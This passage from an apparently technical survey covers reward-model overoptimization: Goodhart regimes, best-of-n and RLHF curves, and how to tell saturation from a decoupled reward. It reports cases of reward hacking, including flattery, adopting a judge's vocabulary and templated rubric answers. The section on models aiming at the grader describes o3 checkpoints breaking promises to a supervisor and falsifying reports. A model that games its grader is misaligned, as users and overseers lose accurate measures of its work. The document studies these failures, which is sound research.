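The exponential error produces an exact plateau. A response of true value g scores s when its error is s − g, and the density of that error is proportional to e^(−2(s − g)), which equals e^(−2s) × e^(2g). The score appears only in the factor e^(−2s), which is the same for every g. Once the score exceeds 1, a higher score therefore gives no further information about true value.

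With a power-law error, true value falls back to its starting level. A perfect response is 11 times as likely as a worthless one to receive a score of 2. That ratio drops to 1.4 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100, where the reward is almost useless for telling them apart.

In the normal column the curve flattens near 1 because little true value is left to gain. In the exponential column it flattens at 0.66, although a third of the reference policy's responses are better than that.

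Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a plateau of this kind in a production system that revised its own prompts. One revision adopted the preferred vocabulary of an automated judge. This raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) classify such outcomes by the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is near zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong when it is negative, which makes further optimization harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead classify outcomes by the final expected true value. In their benign form, the correlation vanishes but true value still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, true value stays below its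 maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition because true value falls as the score rises, but weak by the 2025 definition because true value ends at 0.5 rather than 0.

Neither scheme has a name for saturation. A run that has gained nearly all the available value would either count as benign or not count as a case of Goodhart's law. Decoupling covers both the weak and strong forms.

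Thick-tailed errors also limit how selective a developer can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between score and true value across all candidates. By this formula, the limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1%, about as selective as best-of-100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

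### Errors that depend on quality

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed independent errors do no lasting damage, the decline Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of true value. The features that earned undeserved reward may also have made the responses worse.

Relaxing independence can remove the guarantee even when the errors look harmless. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value is standard normal. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and the reward model scores all other responses exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But a score of 10 requires either a response 10 standard deviations above the mean or a middling response with an error of about 9. That error is only 4.5 standard deviations,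 so the second case is far more likely. As the score rises, expected true value therefore levels off at no more than 1. If every response had the same noise, expected true value would keep rising by 0.2 per point of score, so scoring the best responses more accurately makes this reward a worse target.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and shows how dependence between the two matters under a KL penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β, as in the earlier formula for the best policy. If the spurious feature is equally common at every level of quality, it leaves the proportions of good and bad responses unchanged. If it is more common among bad responses, it shifts probability toward them, and this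 shift can outweigh the effect of true acceptability as β shrinks.

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good and earn a reward of 1. One in ten of the bad responses contains flattery and earns 2, and the rest earn 0. The optimal policy gives good responses 62% of the time at β = 1, 54% at β = 0.5 and 15% at β = 0.25. Mild optimization increases the share of good responses because flattery is rare in the reference policy, but strong optimization makes flattery common.

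Dependence can also reverse the usual effect of the tails. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly on bad responses, and true value averages 1 before optimization. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average true value falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, it is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail does more damage because an error of a given size then comes from a worse response. So a developer can't conclude from light tails alone that a reward is safe to optimize.

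### A correlation that fails under optimization

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that were poor from the start. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, exclude these using a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves lower true reward than the base policy.

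In one simulation, self-driving cars were supposed to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When trained to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty they found, it was 16.81.

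The threshold makes the definition easy to apply but also lenient. Under this definition, a policy has not hacked its reward if its value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 17, or if its value stays at 20 while the proxy climbs, even though the proxy may have decoupled from value in both cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the gain in true reward. If the correlation under the base policy is r, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

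gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's responses, minus 1. It penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For best-of-n with long responses it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, by the same ranking argument as the earlier KL formula.

If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is 0.44 standard deviations for n = 4 samples and 0.19 for n = 16, and it disappears beyond about 20 samples. With independent normal noise, the actual gain at n = 16 would be 1.4 standard deviations. The guarantee is smaller because it must hold for every kind of error compatible with the same correlation.

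Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five responses:

| Response | Probability | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reward model ranks a, b and c correctly, and they make up 96% of the language model's responses. It overrates d and gives its highest score to e, a bad response that appears once in 200 draws. The correlation between proxy reward and true value is 0.93, so the reward model would look excellent in a routine check on ordinary responses.

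Best-of-n returns a given response when at least one of the n draws is that response and none scores higher. For c, the probability is 0.96^n − 0.80^n, because all n draws must come from a, b and c but not all from a and b. Repeating this for each response gives the averages below. The last column shows the averages when selection uses the true values instead of the reward model's scores.

| n | Proxy reward | True value | True value with a perfect selector |
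|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 87 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

True value peaks at n = 8, where the curve is nearly flat and could be mistaken for saturation. The difference between the last two columns is the headroom, the true value that a better selector could still gain from the same responses. It is 0.12 at the peak and 0.41 at n = 32. The result first counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition at n = 87, when true value drops just below its starting level. None of this requires heavy tails, since every score lies between 0 and 1.

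In a variant, Wahi assigns a proxy reward of 0.90 to the most common response, a, although it is worthless. True value then falls as soon as selection begins. The correlation between proxy reward and true value is −0.43 under the reference policy, so an ordinary sample of responses would reveal the fault before anyone optimized against the proxy. The rare bad response is more dangerous because the same sample would probably miss it.

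### Models that aim at the grader

In these examples, selection or training makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not the policy represents the reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

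The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents saying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it was told the grader prefers, its belief about the grader has changed its behaviour. The documents give users a different preference because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

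Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased from the early to the late checkpoints. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

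In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

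Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred style. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its tests, the average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 15 points after such training, compared with 2 in the original.

The graders in these experiments score code, and none of the models tested was trained against a Bradley-Terry reward model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages may not carry over to released models. The direction of the change still matters for decoupling. In the earlier examples, h came from particular features, such as flattery, that developers could identify and penalize. For a reward-seeking policy, h can come from anything the policy believes the grader rewards, so correcting the reward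 model may change which behaviour the policy adopts without reducing its reliance on the grader.

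## Reading the curve of true value against optimization

The usual way to look for either failure is to plot true value, or a stand-in for it, against the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues drew the first systematic set of these curves in 2022, and many later studies reuse their design or equations. Such a curve can rule out some explanations, but only once we know what curve a flawless reward would produce.

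### The founding experiment

The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. The gold reward model labelled pairs of this policy's responses without simulated annotator error, so the response with the higher gold reward was always labelled as better. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the labelled pairs for validation and left out two very small proxies that were barely more accurate than guessing. They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

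They then optimized against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. With both methods, average gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

The pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, as ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

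### The equations and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that two short equations fit the average gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n equation after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The equation for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

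The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mislabels α/2β, the location of the maximum, as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the curve peaks at a height of 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats.

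| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gold reward on this curve stays within 10% of its maximum from about n = 17 to n = 2,800, so an experimenter who stopped at 1,000 samples would probably report a plateau.

For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 put the peak at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36. Halving β moves the peak to d = 20, or about 400 nats. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in a fitted coefficient can move the predicted peak far.

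Fitting either equation to a curve that has not yet turned is also risky because the fit can predict a fall that never happens. Suppose true value saturates as 1 − e^(−d). A best-of-n equation that matches this curve at d = 0.75 and d = 1.5 has α = 0.89 and β = 0.25, and stays within 0.02 of it up to d = 1.5. But it predicts a peak at d = 1.8 and a fall to 0.44 by d = 3, where the real curve has reached 0.95. A positive β is therefore not evidence of decoupling until someone has observed the fall, as Gao and colleagues did.

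### What the coefficients may mean

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the four forms of Goodhart's law. In their experiments, proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d. They attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, in which noise makes true reward grow more slowly than proxy reward from the start. They attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

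The main support for this reading is the earlier noise formula, under which true value cannot fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a very narrow range. Since gold reward did fall, the errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the responses in some other way.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a broader version for best-of-n when true value is bounded. If the errors are independent of true value and the logarithm of their density never curves upward, true value cannot fall as n grows, whatever its distribution. Normal, logistic and two-sided exponential errors meet the density condition. A fall therefore points to errors that have heavier tails or depend on true value.

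The interpretation also fits the smooth fall in β as proxies grew, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of increasing robustness. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy. But a good fit does not prove that the two terms measure separate mechanisms, because β reflects curvature from any source, as the saturating example shows.

Comparing policies of different sizes comes closer to separating the two failures. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less gold reward from optimization. Yet gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly equal. The larger policy apparently had less left to gain but was no more prone to exploit the proxy. The researchers tested only two policy sizes, so this result is suggestive.

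Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

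Even a perfect reward produces diminishing returns when true value is plotted against n, the number of responses drawn. Suppose the true values of responses follow a standard normal distribution and we pick the response with the highest true value. The expected best of 10 draws is 1.54. Another 90 draws raise it by 0.97 to 2.51, and another 900 raise it by only 0.73 to 3.24. A proof in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the bound that the expected best of n such draws never exceeds √(2 log n).

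Better responses have become harder to find here, but value has not saturated in the sense used so far, since another unit of quality is worth as much at 3 as at 0.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Shifting a standard normal distribution up by δ without changing its shape requires a KL divergence of δ²/2, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that, in its model with normally distributed rewards, no policy can do better than this shift. The average gain is at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and K is the KL divergence.

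This explains why Gao and colleagues' choice of d, the square root of KL divergence, is useful. When rewards are normally distributed, even ideal optimization looks concave when plotted against KL divergence but almost straight against d. In the example with a perfect reward, the gain per unit of d is 1.30 at n = 10 and 1.33 at n = 1,000.

The square root helps only as far as the normal distribution fits. If answers are scored only as correct or incorrect and 20% of draws are correct, a perfect selector succeeds 89% of the time with 10 draws and 99% with 20, and the curve cannot exceed 100% whatever the horizontal axis.

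KL divergence also increases with changes unrelated to the reward. A policy can move away from the reference policy by changing its spelling conventions, without gaining any proxy or gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows roughly with log n. Curves for the two methods therefore look quite different when plotted against KL divergence.

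Plotting true value against proxy reward avoids these problems because the curve doesn't depend on how hard a given score was to reach. The table compares the perfect reward with one that has independent, normal errors with the same variance as true value.

| n | Perfect reward: proxy reward | Perfect reward: true value | Noisy reward: proxy reward | Noisy reward: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
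| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Both curves of true value flatten when plotted against n. When plotted against proxy reward, they are straight lines, with slope 1 for the perfect reward and slope 0.5 for the noisy one, so neither case explains a curve that bends on that plot.

On these axes, Gao and colleagues' two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

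The proxy scale also has a weakness, because its units are partly a matter of convention. If true value levels off exactly as the log-sigmoid does, it will flatten when plotted against raw scores but form a straight line against log-sigmoid scores. A fall in true value is more robust to the choice of scale, because an increasing transformation of the score does not change which response best-of-n selects. It can stretch or squeeze the horizontal axis, but it cannot turn a falling curve into a rising one.

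### What a fall or a plateau rules out

Saturation alone can flatten true value but not lower it. So if true value falls while the proxy reward is still rising, saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the increase in proxy reward must come from harmful features or come at the expense of something the reward omits.

The curve can also fall when the reward model is accurate, because optimization can have harmful side effects of its own. Suppose we select with the perfect reward but subtract 0.01 from true value for each response drawn, to account for computing. The net value is 1.44 at n = 10, 1.51 at n = 100 and −6.76 at n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects, such as a loss of variety across answers or of skills that the training prompts never use. Before attributing a fall to the reward model, one should therefore check that the vertical axis measures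 only the value of the responses being scored.

It also matters whether the proxy reward is still rising, because if it falls along with true value, the training itself may have become unstable. A fall in true value can also come after saturation, since a policy may use up most of the worthwhile improvements before it starts to gain reward through harmful features.

When true value levels off as proxy reward rises, the cause could be either saturating value or a decoupled signal, even if the measurements are exact. The plateau may also be the broad top of a curve that is about to fall. Optimizing harder can show whether it is, and with best-of-n this only requires drawing more responses. If true value then falls, the reward has decoupled, but if it stays level, either cause is still possible.

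### How often a curve can turn

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove which shapes the curve of true value can take under best-of-n and related selection methods. They named four regimes: monotonic improvement, where true value keeps rising; reward hacking, where it rises and then falls; reward grokking, where it falls and then rises; and immediate decline, where any optimization makes the responses worse. A saturating run has no regime of its own and would count as monotonic improvement.

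Their theorem states that the curve for any bounded true value has at most one peak or trough, which would make the best n easy to find. That is too broad. Rank responses by proxy reward, and suppose that those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1% have a true value of 1, while all others are worthless. The average true value under best-of-n is then

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

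It rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at about n = 45, and climbs to 0.99 by n = 5,000.

A result from Gui and colleagues corrects the claim. They plot the average true value of responses against their rank by proxy reward, and prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than this plot. Best-of-n averages the plot with weights that shift toward the top ranks as n grows, and this averaging can remove turns but not add them. If true value rises and then falls with rank, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. In the counterexample, true value rises, falls and rises again with rank, so the best-of-n curve can have two turns.

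For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the curve's early and late directions depend on different things. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that a second draw helps exactly when the reward model ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. With two draws, the selection matters only when one answer is correct and the other is not, and a random pick would be right in half of those cases. With many draws, success depends on whether the highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers.

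Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of incorrect answers have mean 0 and a larger standard deviation s. Correct answers win at first because of their higher mean, but incorrect ones win eventually because their scores spread more widely. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at around

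n = exp((difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

The formula gives about 7 draws for s = 1.5 and about 3,000 for s = 1.25. Yet the two reward models have almost the same accuracy on random pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, 71% and 73%. The formula is only a rough guide, since it leaves out how many answers are correct and doesn't give the exact peak. But it shows why a standard accuracy test is little help in predicting where a curve will turn.

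A rising curve is also weak evidence about true value at larger n. Suppose two reward models differ only in how they order responses within the top 0.1%, and true value lies between 0 and 1. Under Gui and colleagues' bound, the models' results can differ by at most 3 percentage points at n = 32, but by as much as 63 points at n = 1,000. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, with mildly heavy-tailed errors, true value was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting level.

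Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. In only 6 of the 65 combinations were the top-scoring eighth of responses correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With one 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy peaked clearly at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, made the selected programs worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points. Drops in accuracy therefore seem uncommon at these small values of n, but the data don't show what would happen with hundreds or thousands of draws.

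### Later training curves

The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). These methods in effect treat β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y, where β is the weight on the KL penalty in the earlier training objective, not Gao and colleagues' coefficient. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, each with seven values of β. As a stand-in for true value, they had GPT-4 compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

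Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a loose constraint, models often did best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

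Gao and colleagues' equation for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fit about as well as their equation. They had used that quadratic for best-of-n. Plotting against d instead of KL divergence therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two equations. A win rate must flatten somewhat because it cannot exceed 100%, but this limit cannot explain a fall.

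By 2026, many developers were using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt, to train models on open-ended tasks. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers.

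The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The horizontal axis shows training steps, which are a poor measure of how hard each gain was to obtain. The important comparison is between the two scores, because they moved in opposite directions on the same answers.

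Yang and colleagues argue that a judge's fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rose. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the policy changes, such as one that gives lower scores to a new style of answer that is just as useful.

The answers make this explanation less likely. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

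Scores also held up better when the researchers randomly left out about half of the criteria at each training step, so that no template could earn the same reward every time. The best medical score was almost unchanged at 31.5%, but the average over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. Exploitation of fixed criteria would explain this improvement, but saturation would not. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the medical difference is small.

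## Other reasons a curve can go flat

Saturation and decoupling both explain why true value has stopped rising while the proxy reward climbs. Before choosing between them, a developer should confirm that the proxy reward is climbing and that the measure of true value can still detect an improvement. It also helps to consider how much the reward model could have learned from the preference data.

### A stalled optimizer

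If the policy stops changing, true value and proxy reward both go flat, so plotting both against training steps is enough to detect the stall. On a plot of true value against proxy reward, a stalled run appears as a cluster of points at the end of the curve, whereas saturation and decoupling extend the curve to the right.

Some curves go flat because a KL penalty has stopped the policy, as intended, and a smaller β would make it move again. In other runs, the gradient nearly vanishes and the policy stops well short of the point where the penalty would stop it.

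Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced vanishing gradients to low reward variance. This is the variance of the scores that a policy's responses to one prompt receive, and it is low when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number for each possible response, and that a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Raising the number for response y changes the average reward at the rate

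π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

If two responses are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the rate for the better one is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, but the gradient is 50 times smaller in the second. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example. It would be a poor fix for a reward model that separates sensible answers widely from gibberish but barely from one another.

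Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. When the variance is low, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly, because its rate of change is also small. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

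The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several proxies, using another reward model as the gold reward. Five learned proxies each ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The researchers made a sixth proxy by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. It had the lowest variance and raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, the learned proxies lost this advantage, as the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

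High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is good. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it ranked outputs poorly and the gold reward did not benefit.

Later work supports the link between variance and speed. *MMR1* (2025) proved that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that combining rubric scores into one number can reduce the variance. For 16 responses per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model, the combined score's variance averaged 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the instruction-following criteria alone.

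Variance also depends on the policy, so a run can start quickly and stall later if the policy's answers to each prompt come to have similar scores. Best-of-n is a useful check at that point because it needs only a correct ranking, so it works even when the gaps between scores are small. If best-of-n with the same reward model still improves the stalled policy's true value, the reward model can rank better answers higher and the problem is in the training.

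*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how a stall looks in the logs. Most of Verma's runs used a program to check each answer instead of a learned reward model. The algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all eight responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

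In a stalled run, most groups are unanimous in this way. In a run that Verma calls saturated, the groups still vary but the average reward has reached a ceiling. For example, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems levelled off at 94% to 95%. Verma's definition of saturation differs from the one used here because it means that the reward itself has stopped rising.

The share of unanimous groups is harder to interpret when the policy's success rate is high. If a policy solves each problem 95% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will be entirely correct. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups will be unanimous. Verma therefore recommends logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. Even then, a dashboard can be misleading. Verma nearly cancelled a run with a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Those steps contained only problems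 the model failed on every attempt. On the remaining steps, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily.

A curve can also go flat because a token limit cuts responses off before they reach an answer. This happened to every response in one of Verma's runs on an arithmetic puzzle, where the limit was 256 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

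Learned reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so the share of groups with identical scores will stay near zero even in a stalled run. It is better to log the standard deviation of the scores within each group. Many versions of GRPO divide by this number, which keeps the gradient from vanishing but also magnifies differences that may be only error.

### A measure that has run out of range

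Developers often measure progress by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed opponent's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the supervised model from before reinforcement learning as the opponent, and gives the rule "RM score up + win-rate flat = reward hacking". This rule is sound only while the win rate has room to rise.

Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a weak opponent has a quality score of 0, and a strong opponent has a score of 4.

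| Quality score of the policy | Win rate against the weak opponent | Win rate against the strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

When the policy improves from 4 to 5, its win rate rises by 1.1 percentage points against the weak opponent and by 23 against the strong one. With 500 prompts, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.7 and 3 points, respectively. An experimenter who used only the weak opponent could easily mistake the improvement for chance, and would see the win rate plateau while the proxy reward kept rising.

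This happened to *AlpacaEval*, an early benchmark for chat models. It first compared every model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and by 2023 GPT-4 was winning 95.3% of the time. In January 2024 the developers made GPT-4 Turbo the opponent to make the benchmark harder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 17.2% for Claude 2 and 29.0% for its successor, Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same improvement in strength would add only about 2.4 points to the win rate of a model that was already winning 95% of its comparisons.

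The same effect occurs in games, where no judge is needed to decide who won. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents whose results against simple scripted opponents levelled off within 250,000 training steps. Their win rates against a small model trained to imitate human players also levelled off well before training ended, but the final agent kept improving against an earlier version that had reached the global top 50 in one format. The equivalent check for a language model is to compare the current policy with a checkpoint from the start of the plateau. A win rate near 50% would mean that the judge prefers neither overall.

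An opponent can also be too strong. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts did little to show how the others compared. Rankings based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with a ranking based on every possible pairing, compared with 0.96 for a mid-level opponent. The researchers estimated that detecting a model that wins 55% of the decisive comparisons would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the opponent. The study ranked different models, but the same problem should arise when comparing successive checkpoints of one policy.

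The highest win rate a policy can record is sometimes below 100%. If a judge picks the worse answer a fifth of the time, the measured win rate cannot exceed 80%, however good the policy becomes. Even with a perfect judge, the limit is 75% if half of the prompts are so easy that both answers tie and a tie counts as half a win.

A stronger opponent may not help on the easy prompts. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, suggests that its win rate has no upper limit because increasingly strong models could replace the human reference work as the opponent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the ceiling against the human work is unclear, since some tasks leave little room to improve on it. A new opponent can extend a measure's range without making a better answer worth having. If comparisons with a strong opponent increasingly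 end in ties, value may really have saturated on those prompts.

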